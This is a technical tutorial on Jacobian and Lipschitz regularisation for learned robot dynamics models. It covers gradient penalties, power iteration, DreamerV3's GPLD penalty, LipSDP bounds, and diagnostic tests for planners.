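*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm because differentiating the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition. This reason is weak for a robot with 12 state variables, since decomposing a 12-by-12 matrix takes little compute. Automatic differentiation can compute a Jacobian-vector product $Jv$, the change in the output for a small step along $v$, without forming $J$. Twelve such products, one per state variable, give the whole matrix.

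Storing full Jacobians takes too much memory when the state is large. A latent state of 2,048 numbers has a Jacobian with 4.2 million entries, so the Jacobians for a batch of 1,024 states take up about 17 gigabytes. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports 16 gigabytes for only ten inputs to a convolutional network.

Power iteration can estimate the spectral norm of the entire network's Jacobian $J$ at one input without storing $J$, because it needs only products with $J$ and $J^{\mathsf T}$. Spectral normalisation applies the same method to each weight matrix. The estimate is the length of $Jv$, where $v$ is the current unit vector. Anil and colleagues sketched this as a way to regularise a whole network with a single term. Frameworks built for ordinary backpropagation compute $J^{\mathsf T}u$ directly, and a second backward pass through that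 calculation gives $Jv$.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) worked out the method for ReLU networks in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*. To compute $Jv$, they pass $v$ forward through the layers without the biases, keeping each unit on or off as it was for the original input. To multiply a vector by $J^\top$, they pass it back through the transposed layers. They found one round accurate enough for image classifiers.

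A dynamics model may need more rounds, because power iteration separates singular values slowly when they are close together. For the 2-by-2 example, starting from $v=(1,0)$, successive estimates are 1.044, 1.066, 1.076 and 1.080. The first is below the limit of 1.05, so a program that stopped there would apply no penalty. For a 12-dimensional Jacobian that stretches one direction by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, a typical random direction stretches by 1.05, and the estimates after one to four rounds are 1.18, 1.37, 1.47 and 1.49. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) makes the general point that a single random direction gives only a lower bound. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) instead uses the Lanczos algorithm, which needs the same kind of products but usually converges in fewer rounds because it combines all the vectors computed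 so far.

Once the program has the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$, it can hold them fixed and differentiate $u^{\mathsf T}Jv$ with respect to the weights, without differentiating through the rounds that produced them. This gives the derivative of the norm whenever the largest singular value is unique.

Random probes take less compute, but they estimate the Frobenius norm. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|Jv\|^2$ equals $\|J\|_F^2$. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) uses a few random projections per input to limit the extra computation. The random vectors can be on the input side, as in $Jv$, or on the output side, as in $J^{\mathsf T}u$, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives both versions. In the 2-by-2 example, output probes with entries of 1 or −1 give either 1.49 or 2.33, which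 average to 1.91, the squared Frobenius norm.

The average over probes is correct only for the squared norm. With a threshold of 1.3, the true squared excess is 0.007, but the two probes give 0 and 0.051, which average 0.026. A one-sided penalty with a single probe therefore also penalizes noise in the norm estimate. Random probes are better suited to a penalty without a threshold.

Finite differences need no special derivatives. The program evaluates the model at $x$ and at $x+hv$ and divides the distance between the predictions by $h$. A random $v$ gives the stretch in only one direction, and in the 2-by-2 example the stretch exceeds 1.05 in only 26% of directions, so it helps to take $v$ from power iteration. The step $h$ can't be too small, because in single precision, rounding errors of about $10^{-7}$ in the predictions become errors in the slope of about 0.001 when $h=10^{-4}$ and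 0.1 when $h=10^{-6}$.

The activation function and batch normalisation both affect training with a gradient penalty. A ReLU network's Jacobian is constant between kinks, so a penalty on it gives the biases no gradient and can't move the kinks by changing them. Smooth activations such as tanh don't have this limitation. Batch normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch, and Johansson and colleagues freeze the batch's mean and variance while computing the penalty.

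### Where the penalty should act

The simplest choice is to apply the penalty at the recorded states, but the model is usually well behaved there because the data already determine its predictions. Compounding error depends on the Jacobian along the line between the true state and the predicted state, because the slopes there set how far apart the model's next predictions from those two states are.

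The gradient penalty can be applied at points between predicted and recorded states, just as a GAN's penalty is applied at points between generated and real samples. To choose these points, the program starts the model at a recorded state, applies the recorded actions for several steps, and picks a random point on the line between each predicted state and the state recorded at the same time. It treats these points as fixed, so it doesn't backpropagate through the rollout. Rollouts should be short early in training, because a poor model can predict states that no robot could reach.

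The closest experimental evidence comes from imitation learning. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares three places to apply a gradient penalty to a learned reward function, which gives high scores to behaviour that resembles an expert's. The first is along lines between the expert's and the learner's states and actions. The other two are around the expert's data and around the learner's, at points made by adding Gaussian noise. All three penalties helped, but penalising along the lines gave the highest returns on the four harder simulated robots, and the noisy versions became unstable late in training on two of them.

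The proposed explanation is that the lines shorten as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, which concentrates the penalty on the region the learner is about to enter. The noise, by contrast, stays the same size. It was also very large, with a variance of 10 in each coordinate, although the observations ran only from −5 to 5. For a robot with 17 state variables, noise of this size moves a typical point by a distance of 13. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against noise of this size than against noisy data in general.

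For a dynamics model, noise about as large as the Euclidean rollout error at the planner's horizon would cover the states to which predictions drift. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\sigma$ should be about that error divided by $\sqrt d$.

Applying the penalty along lines between unrelated recorded states is riskier, because points on those lines may not be valid states. For example, if the state contains the cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle, the midpoint between pointing up, (1, 0), and hanging down, (−1, 0), is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any angle. A penalty there constrains the model at a state that neither the pendulum nor a good rollout visits.

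### Setting the weight

A squared penalty always leaves some excess if the data favour a steeper model. Suppose the state is one number with unit variance, noise in the recordings favours a slope of 1.5, and the limit is 1.05. Minimising $(1.5-k)^2+\lambda\max(0,k-1.05)^2$ gives

$$k=1.05+\frac{0.45}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 1.275 for λ = 1, 1.091 for λ = 10 and 1.054 for λ = 100. Even 1.091 allows almost seven times as much growth over 50 steps as 1.05. An unsquared penalty, $\lambda\max(0,k-1.05)$, behaves differently. It brings the slope exactly to the limit once λ reaches 0.9. Its gradient doesn't fade near the limit, though, so training can oscillate there. A third option is to raise λ while the measured norms stay above the limit and lower it when they fall below, as Zhou and colleagues do for GANs.

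Values of the penalty weight λ from GANs do not carry over to dynamics models. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) tries weights from 1 to 20 and tracks the ratio of the penalty to the rest of the loss. That ratio is more useful to copy than the weight, because a dynamics model's squared error may fall a thousandfold during training, making a fixed λ a thousand times stronger relative to the error.

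Whether to reduce λ over time depends on the threshold. A penalty with no threshold pulls the Jacobian towards zero even when the model is good, so λ has to shrink as the data accumulate. In the imitation-learning experiments, a target of zero worked badly unless λ was very small. With a one-sided penalty whose limit is at or above the system's Lipschitz constant, λ doesn't need to shrink, and reducing it would remove the constraint just when the planner starts to rely on the model.

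The penalty also takes time and memory, because training has to store the derivative's computation to differentiate it again. *HG2P* (2024), which penalises the gradient of a value function at noisy states, applies the penalty only every fifth training step. Computing the Jacobian for only a random subset of each batch can also reduce the work.

### Matching the Jacobian instead of shrinking it

Janvier and Meunier tested whether penalising the Jacobian's size stabilises long rollouts. They trained models of a system's rate of change on rollouts of at most five steps, adding to the loss the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, estimated from ten random directions, with no threshold. The penalty stabilised the model of a chaotic equation for flame fronts, though other methods did better. On a rotating rigid body, it was the worst of the methods they compared. They attribute this to the difficulty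 of balancing smoothness against fit, particularly when the penalty weight λ can be checked only on short rollouts. The rigid body's dynamics probably contributed too. Its angular momentum vector turns without changing length, so the Jacobian of the rate has to be large even though the vector never grows, and the penalty discourages the model from learning that rotation.

Penalising the difference between the model's Jacobian and the system's avoids this problem. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, prove that if the two Jacobians differ by at most ε everywhere in spectral norm, the Lipschitz constants of the model and the system also differ by at most ε. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a limit $L$.

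When the equations are known, for example when the network is to be a fast substitute for a slow simulator, random probes can compare the two Jacobians directly. When they are unknown, Janvier and colleagues use successive points on a recorded trajectory. With $\epsilon(x)$ for the error in the predicted rate, the penalty is

$$\frac{\|\epsilon(x_{t+1})-\epsilon(x_t)\|^2}{\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2},$$

so it limits how fast the model's error changes along the trajectory. The table gives the mean squared error on long test rollouts, of 640 to 10,000 steps. The short training rollouts had two steps for the two bodies and the flame front and five for the rigid body. The longer ones had five steps for the two bodies and ten for the other systems.

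| System | Short training rollouts | Longer training rollouts | Short, with exact matching | Short, with finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies | $4.9\times10^{15}$ | 0.017 | 0.010 | 264 |
| Rigid body | 14,100 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Flame front | $4.8\times10^{14}$ | 2.9 | 850,000 | 3.6 |

These are very large reductions in long-range rollout error. The models trained on longer rollouts also had more accurate Jacobians than the short-rollout baselines on all three systems, although their predicted rates were less accurate. Much of the benefit of long training rollouts seems to come from the more accurate Jacobians.

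The finite-difference version sometimes produced trajectories that collapsed on the rigid body, despite the low average error. It also checks the Jacobian only in the direction the system was moving, so it doesn't measure the effect of a disturbance from the side. The trajectories came from numerical simulation, and with real recordings, taking differences between successive rates would amplify the noise. For a controlled robot, a change of action between two recordings also changes the error, so the penalty would mix the effects of state and action.

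### A sampled penalty for corrective examples

*CCIL*, the method that generates corrective examples for controllers that copy an expert, trains its dynamics model with a sampled penalty. The version that Ke and colleagues print in their main text has no gradient to guide training. Their appendix gives one that works, the unsquared one-sided penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\Delta}\max\big(0,\ \hat f'(s+\Delta,a)-L\big),$$

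where Δ is Gaussian noise and $\hat f'$ is a finite-difference slope. The appendix says that the experiments used "the sampling-based penalty", a name that Ke and colleagues give to both versions. Presumably they trained with this one, since the other could not have had any effect.

They tried limits of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for each of the network's two layers, giving limits of 4, 9, 25 and 100 for the whole network. They combined these with λ of 0.3 or 0.5 and noise between 0.0001 and 0.0005. They then chose the model with the smallest theoretical error bound for its examples, calculated with the target $L$. A soft penalty doesn't ensure that the model meets this target, so the bound may not hold.

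The noise is also small. For a pendulum with three state variables, it moves a recorded state by less than 0.001 on average. The method accepts examples up to 0.01 away, so training never evaluates the penalty over most of that distance.

The appendix lists three further losses. One is spectral normalisation. Another gives each recording its own penalty weight, which training can lower by adding a fixed amount of about 1 to the loss, so that the model can stay steep on a few recordings of impacts. The third reduces the weight of recordings that the model cannot fit. As printed, it adds the weights to the loss instead of subtracting them, so training could minimise it by ignoring all the data.

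Ke and colleagues tested *CCIL* on 14 simulated tasks with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for the eight walking and manipulation tasks, which were run with noise in the sensors and motors. Plain copying trains on the expert's data alone, and noisy copying adds noise to the recorded states but keeps the expert's actions.

| Task | Plain copying | Noisy copying | *CCIL* |
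|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,984 ± 673 | 1,564 ± 1,012 | 2,631 ± 304 |
| Walker | 1,923 ± 1,410 | 2,893 ± 1,077 | 3,538 ± 573 |
| Ant | 2,965 ± 203 | 3,777 ± 442 | 3,338 ± 474 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,309 ± 795 | 8,469 ± 739 | 8,757 ± 379 |
| Coffee pull | 3,553 ± 233 | 3,073 ± 786 | 4,168 ± 193 |
| Button press | 3,693 ± 105 | 3,663 ± 63 | 3,775 ± 91 |
| Coffee push | 1,288 ± 746 | 2,551 ± 858 | 2,484 ± 976 |
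| Drawer close | 3,247 ± 469 | 4,227 ± 19 | 4,145 ± 76 |

*CCIL* had a higher mean than plain copying on all eight tasks. The full set of 14 also includes a racing car with a laser scanner and three drone tasks, and Ke and colleagues count *CCIL* as the best method on 10 of the 14.

Most of these comparisons test the corrective examples, and only the pendulum experiment separates their effect from that of the penalty. In that experiment, using corrective examples from a model trained without the penalty gave slightly better results than plain copying but worse results than the full method. This is modest evidence that the penalty helps, and it comes from a system with smooth dynamics and few dimensions.

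### GPLD: a penalty inside DreamerV3

Sonigra and Kumar developed a gradient penalty for DreamerV3, which trains its controller on rollouts of a latent world model. They call the penalty gradient-penalized latent dynamics (GPLD).

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. A memory $h$ of 2,048 numbers carries information from step to step, and 32 random variables $z$, each with 16 possible values, describe the current moment. When an observation is available, the model draws $z$ from the posterior, a distribution that depends on both $h$ and the encoded observation $e$. A rollout has no observations, so the model draws $z$ from the prior, which depends only on $h$. A recurrent network then computes the next $h$.

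GPLD penalises the posterior. If $q_i(h,e)$ is the list of 16 probabilities for the $i$-th variable, the penalty is the average squared Frobenius norm

$$\frac1{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\big\|J_{q_i}(h,e)\big\|_F^2 ,$$

with no threshold. For each variable, the program draws 16 random signs, adds up the probabilities with those signs, and takes the squared length of the gradient of the sum. It does this for a random half of the states in each batch. The weight after $T$ updates is

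$$\lambda_T=\max\Big(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1+T/1000}},\ 0.001\Big),$$

which falls from 0.5 to 0.15 after 10,000 updates and 0.05 after 100,000. The floor of 0.001 would take about 250 million updates to reach, so it plays no part in these experiments.

Sonigra and Kumar compared the two programs on 18 simulated control tasks in which the controller receives physical measurements such as joint angles. They used five random seeds, a million environment steps and the same GPLD settings throughout. The average relative gain in return was 17.7%, or 10.4% without the hopping robot task, which gained 141%. The median gain was about 7%. Return fell on one task, by 4%. The table shows five of the tasks.

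| Task | DreamerV3 | With GPLD |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 238 ± 16 | 305 ± 15 |
| Cheetah run | 673 ± 15 | 763 ± 39 |
| Hopper hop | 82 ± 79 | 197 ± 42 |
| Walker run | 459 ± 123 | 627 ± 77 |
| Finger turn, easy | 941 ± 9 | 903 ± 40 |

On the hopper, the baseline varied between runs by almost as much as its mean, so the exact gain is very uncertain. The gains on the acrobot and the cheetah are clearer relative to the variation between runs. Sonigra and Kumar also ran two tasks with a four-legged robot for four million steps, and GPLD reached high returns earlier than the baseline and stayed higher.

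The average gain was smaller when learning from camera images, and the hopper learned more slowly at first than without the penalty. Sonigra and Kumar suspected this was because the model had to learn to interpret images and to predict at the same time. They started both programs with the image encoder and decoder of an already trained model, and GPLD then did better on both tasks they tried.

In further experiments, a constant penalty did worse than the decaying one, and penalising more states per batch did not steadily improve results. Penalising only the posterior worked at least as well as penalising only the prior or both.

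Training took 1.51 times as long as the baseline, which took two hours per 500,000 steps. Halving the initial weight doesn't change the amount of computation, but the ratio was then 1.23, so Sonigra and Kumar think 1.2 to 1.3 is more typical. The ratio was 1.11 with a quarter of the states and 1.68 with all of them. Because the programs had the same amount of experience but different computing times, the results don't show what DreamerV3 could have done with the extra hours.

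GPLD does not limit the constant in the rollout bound, so these gains do not support that bound. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* derives the bound for latent models from the Lipschitz constant of the latent transition, the map from one latent state and action to the next. In DreamerV3 that map consists of the prior and the recurrent network, and GPLD penalises neither. It smooths the inference of the latent state from an observation. This affects the prior only indirectly, through a separate loss that trains the prior to agree with the posterior.

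Sonigra and Kumar measured returns and how much each distribution changed when they slightly disturbed its inputs, but they did not report rollout error. On the two tasks they show, the posterior changed less with GPLD, and in several cases so did the prior. This check matters because the penalty can fall without the posterior becoming smoother. With two possible values, the slope of a probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a posterior that is certain at every recorded state and jumps in between would have a small penalty. The disturbances ranged up to 10% of the input's average size, so the smaller change in the posterior makes jumps close to the data less likely.

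Rollouts use the prior, so if the benefit came mainly from slower error growth in rollouts, penalising the prior should have helped at least as much as penalising the posterior. It helped less, although neither penalty limited how steep the recurrent network could be. Steadier inference from observations is at least as plausible a source of the gains.

### Penalties and built-in bounds

A Lipschitz bound built into the weights also holds between the points where the gradient is penalised. With only the penalty, a planner searching for high predicted rewards may find a region between those points where the model's output changes sharply. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help there, because points that are never sampled don't contribute to the loss.

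A gradient penalty is more precise than a limit on the layers because it acts on the slope of the whole network, while the limit acts on the product of the layer norms, which may be much larger. A penalty with a limit of 1 would not affect the two-unit ReLU network for the pendulum's velocity cutoff, although its layer norms multiply to 2. Johansson and colleagues make the same objection to penalising layer norms, and report better accuracy on new images when they penalise the Jacobian. Sandwich layers narrow the gap between the certified and the true constant but don't remove the difficulty with residual models.

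During training, spectral normalisation estimates one norm per weight matrix at each update, whatever the batch size. A gradient penalty estimates one norm per sampled point and then differentiates it, which is why GPLD's running time rises with the share of states it penalises. Sandwich layers need a matrix inverse per layer. After training, a penalised network predicts as fast as an ordinary one, and so does a normalised network if its rescaled weights are stored.

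The evidence is mixed on whether gradient penalties or constraints on each layer give a better fit. Wei and colleagues' penalised networks lost more accuracy than networks with sandwich layers when data were scarce, but their penalty acted on a single constant estimated from each batch, not on the Jacobian at each point. For value networks, Zheng and colleagues found that a penalty near the data worked clearly better than a cap on every layer. Ke and colleagues leave the question open, but they expect spectral normalisation to suit systems that are smooth everywhere and penalties to suit robots that make and break contact, because a penalised model can still be steep where fitting the data requires it.

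A designer can also use both, with a loose limit in the weights and a tighter one in the penalty. For the pendulum, the designer might constrain the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at most 4 and set the penalty's target to 1.48 near the data. If a rollout then crosses a steep, unsampled region, its error grows by a factor of at most 4 in that step, and the weight limit is still loose enough for the network to fit the true dynamics.

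## Checking the constant and finding what went wrong

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, and all the exact methods listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, designers find a lower bound by searching for inputs where the network's output changes quickly, and prove an upper bound from the weights.

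### Lower bounds from sampling and search

The spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the simplest check is to compute it at many inputs and keep the largest value. For a model with a dozen state variables, computing the singular values exactly is best, because a few rounds of power iteration can underestimate the norm.

Random sampling easily misses steep regions when there are many dimensions. A region a third as wide as the whole space in each of 12 dimensions fills about 1/530,000 of the volume, and 10,000 uniform samples will all miss it 98% of the time. Gradient ascent searches better. It starts from the steepest samples and repeatedly changes the state and action in the direction that increases the norm, staying within the range the robot can reach.

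Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm does not work for ReLU networks because their Jacobian is constant between kinks, so the norm has zero derivative with respect to the input. The program can instead move two inputs to increase the ratio of output distance to input distance, since the ratio for any pair is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Either search can stop at a local maximum. Knuth and colleagues used an extreme-value fit to extrapolate beyond the largest slope found, but this gives a level of confidence, not a proof.

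### What a pair of bounds allows one to claim

Suppose a direct model has three weight matrices with spectral norm 2 and ReLU activations, and the largest Jacobian norm at 10,000 sampled inputs is 1.3. The product of the layer norms is 8, so the constant is between 1.3 and 8.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No difference between inputs grows more than eightfold in a step | Proved |
| The constant is below 1.2 | Disproved |
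| The constant is below 1.5 | Undecided |
| The constant is 1.3 | Not supported |
| The model is too steep, because its constant is 8 | Not supported |

Over a ten-step rollout, the error bound is 153 million times the one-step error with a constant of 8, but 43 times with a constant of 1.3. The designer can report that the network stretched small differences by a factor of at most 1.3 at the sampled inputs, which is useful if the samples come from states the planner visits. This doesn't make the factor of 43 a guarantee. More sampling can only raise the estimate of 1.3, so proving a limit of 1.5 requires a tighter upper bound.

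Before computing any upper bound on the constant, the designer can improve the result with no downside by deleting the columns of the first weight matrix that multiply the action. This works because the rollout bound depends only on the constant in the state with the action held fixed. The result holds for every action.

### LipSDP

The product of norms treats each layer's worst case separately. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, which bounds all the layers together. LipSDP uses the same property of ReLU as the proof for the pendulum's velocity cutoff, $q_i(d_i-q_i)\ge0$, where $d_i$ and $q_i$ are the changes in a hidden unit's input and output. Tanh also has this property.

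For a network with one hidden layer, let $\Delta x$ be a change in the input and $W_1$ the output matrix, so the output changes by $W_1q$. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, and a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ for each hidden unit, such that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_1q\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,q_i(d_i-q_i)\qquad\text{for all }\Delta x\text{ and }q .$$

The right-hand side is never negative for any change the network can produce, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression that is never negative exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix are linear in ρ and the λs, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum. A deeper network adds one term for each extra hidden unit.

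For the velocity cutoff, setting both λs to 1 reproduces the earlier proof, with ρ = 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that one choice of the λs reproduces the product of norms exactly. The solver can only improve on that choice, so LipSDP's bound is never worse than the product.

LipSDP can still overestimate the constant because it allows every combination of unit slopes between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ returns $x$, so its constant is 1. Its two units are never active together, but LipSDP allows for that case and gives 2.

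The same example shows a problem with Fazlyab and colleagues' evidence that their LipSDP bounds nearly equal the true constants of networks trained on handwritten digits. Their evidence is that the bounds lie close to a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. That norm is a valid lower bound only if some input gives every unit a slope of 1. It is 2 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, twice the true constant. Their comparison shows that LipSDP came close to the best possible result for a method that uses only the range of slopes, but the true constants could be lower.

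Fazlyab and colleagues describe three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has a separate λ for each unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds terms that link pairs of units, but these terms rest on a false inequality. Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, while the outputs change by 1 and 0. The inequality requires the difference in input changes (0) times the difference in output changes (1) to be at least the square of the difference in output changes, which would mean 0 ≥ 1. A bound from LipSDP-Network is therefore not guaranteed to hold, and a designer should use one of the other two versions.

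Computation time rises steeply with network size. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 units and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled 500 layers of 100 units in 12 minutes by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' constants, which makes the bound somewhat looser. Many dynamics models are small enough to handle without splitting, such as Younger's, which have two hidden layers of 256 units.

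For a residual model, the designer should include the copied state in the output rather than bound the network and add 1. The model $s-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ has a slope of 1 or 0, so its constant is 1, but adding the two constants gives 2. With the copied state included, the inequality holds with ρ = 1 and λ = 1, because

$$\Delta s^2-(\Delta s-q)^2=2q(\Delta s-q)+q^2 .$$

### Faster and more local bounds

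Later methods reduce the computation required. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer methods.

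| Method | Tightness | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | Same optimum as LipSDP | Gradient-type methods, with much less memory |
| ECLipsE | Nearly as tight | One small semidefinite program per layer |
| ECLipsE-Fast and its variants | Usually looser than ECLipsE | A formula per layer, with no solver |
| Product of norms | Usually the loosest | One spectral norm per layer |

ECLipsE-Fast passes a matrix from layer to layer that records how strongly the earlier layers can amplify each direction. Suppose the first layer doubles one input and halves another, and the next layer uses only the halved one. The Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the product of norms is 2. ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.44 because it uses a single λ for the whole layer, set by the strongest direction. One of Syed and Hu's variants sets a separate λ for each unit from sums of matrix entries, and gives exactly 0.5. The tightest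 variant depends on the network, but each gives a valid upper bound, so the designer can run them all and keep the smallest.

None of these methods uses the biases, so their bounds are global. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the constant within a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, they calculate the range of each unit's input when the network's input is in the ball. If a ReLU unit's input cannot reach zero, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1, and they use that slope in the bound for the next layer. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between 1 and 3, one unit is always on and the other always off, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1.

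On a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product of norms was $3.07\times10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the ball's centre was 0.0015. The local upper bound came close to 0.0015 once the ball was small enough. For the two most accurate versions, it dropped sharply at radii of 1/25 and 1/125. Most dynamics models have far fewer layers, so the gain from using a local bound would be smaller. To use local bounds for a rollout, the designer has to cover the region with overlapping balls so that the line between the true and predicted states stays inside them.

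*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) also tracks the range of each unit's input, but measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. For a model with $m$ outputs, the resulting constant must be multiplied by $\sqrt m$ to give a guaranteed Euclidean constant.

Wang and colleagues analyze a linear system connected to a neural network, which is also the form of a residual model, rather than only the network's Lipschitz constant. They look for a distance measure under which any two trajectories approach each other. They also bound the total squared difference between two trajectories by γ times the total squared difference between their disturbances. If the one-step errors are treated as the disturbance, this bounds the total squared rollout error without multiplying by a worst-case factor at every step. Wang and colleagues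 did not apply the method to learned dynamics models, and it cannot work for systems that amplify small differences indefinitely.

### Four tests, in order

A good Lipschitz constant does not show that the model is accurate, so the designer also has to test its predictions. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, because a fault there would also make the later results unreliable.

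The designer should check the one-step error on held-out data for each variable in physical units, looking at the largest errors as well as the average. Swapping the actions between records shows whether the model uses them, because the error stays the same if it doesn't. For an accurate pendulum model tested on uniformly random torques, swapping raises the typical error in angular velocity to about 0.25.

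When rollout error is plotted against horizon, a straight line on a logarithmic error scale means that the error grows by a constant factor per step. For example, an error that rises this way from 0.1 to 0.4 in ten steps grows by about 15% per step. A straight line on an ordinary scale suggests that errors are adding up without amplification. The average signed error shows whether predictions drift in one direction.

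To check the Lipschitz constant on the states the planner visits, the program should save the states and actions from every rollout the planner compares, including those it rejects, and compute the norm of the model's Jacobian at each saved point. Sonigra and Kumar did something similar when they measured their latent model's sensitivity to small disturbances along generated trajectories.

The designer should test the model in the real system by comparing the planner's predicted reward with the reward the robot received, and by checking whether the model predicted failures before they happened. In Younger's navigation tasks, with a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation occurred within ten steps after 0.04% of the steps where the model predicted that the plan was safe, and after 3% of the steps where it predicted that the plan was unsafe. Most violations therefore came after the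 model had predicted danger and the planner had found no safe plan.

### Common failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error stays high while the penalty is active | The limit is below the system's own constant | Retrain without the penalty and see whether held-out error falls | Raise the limit |
| Rollouts settle or drift when the system does not | The model contracts too strongly, or has a constant bias | Compare how fast two nearby rollouts and two nearby recordings separate; check the signed error | Raise the limit for contraction; train on longer rollouts for bias |
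| The model meets the limit at the data but exceeds it where the planner goes | The penalty acts only at sampled points | Compute Jacobian norms on the planner's states | Add those states to the penalty and collect data there, or limit the weights |
| The model smears an impact over several steps | A continuous model cannot reproduce a jump | Plot predicted and recorded velocities around impacts | Exempt impacts from the penalty, or model contact separately |
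| One variable accounts for almost the whole constant | Badly chosen units | Look for a single large entry in the Jacobian's top singular vectors | Rescale the data and estimate the limit again |
| Predictions barely respond to the action | The penalty weight λ is too large | Swap actions between records | Lower λ, and penalise only the derivative in the state |

Penalising only the derivative with respect to the state can still weaken the model's response to actions, because the state and action pass through the same later layers. If a large λ shrinks the weights in those layers, the model responds less to both.

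### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a wheeled robot's model has a penalty with a limit of 1.05, and the recordings contain no speeds above 1 metre per second. The planner predicts a total reward of 90 for its plans, but the robot receives 55.

The one-step error on held-out data is at most 0.01, and swapping actions raises it to 0.08, so the model fits the recordings and responds to actions. On held-out trajectories, the rollout error after ten steps is 0.09. The largest Jacobian norm on those trajectories is 1.04, which gives a bound of 0.12, so the error is within the bound. On the planner's own rollouts, however, the norm reaches 1.9. The high values all occur in the last five steps, where the planner drives faster than in any recording.

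The designer first adds the planner's states to the penalty and retrains. Then the designer also records 20 fast runs and retrains again.

| Model | Largest norm on planner's states | One-step error at high speed | Ten-step error in real runs | Predicted reward | Received reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 90 | 55 |
| With the wider penalty | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 80 | 57 |
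| With the fast runs too | 1.06 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 66 | 64 |

The wider penalty stops the amplification and cuts the ten-step error by three quarters, but the robot barely performs better. The model is still wrong at high speed because the penalty adds no information about how the robot behaves there. If the designer had changed the penalty and the data at the same time, they might have credited the penalty with an improvement that came from the data.

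### Why a planner can exploit a smooth model

A Lipschitz limit restricts how much predictions can differ between inputs, but it doesn't restrict how far they are from the truth. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its speed, but tips over and earns nothing above 1 metre per second. The recorded speeds stop at 0.9. A model that predicts a reward equal to the speed fits every recording exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the planner can choose speeds up to 2, it chooses 2, predicts a reward of 2 and receives 0. A flatter model, whose slope falls to 0.5 beyond the data, predicts a reward of 1.45 at that speed, so the planner still chooses 2.

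A Lipschitz bound rules out tall, narrow errors. With a constant of 1, a false peak that rises 2 above its surroundings has to extend at least 2 units in every direction. But the remaining errors are broad, so a planner finds them easily. A planner that samples 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of missing an error that covers 0.01% of plans, but almost never misses one that covers 10%. A planner that follows gradients can climb a broad false slope from far away.

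Accurate predictions for every candidate plan limit how bad the planner's choice can be. If each plan's predicted total reward is within ε of its true reward, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because the prediction can be up to ε too high for the chosen plan and up to ε too low for the best one. A lower Lipschitz constant helps only if it reduces ε. Where there are no data, the designer has to collect some or keep the planner out, as Knuth and colleagues do by restricting it to a trusted region.

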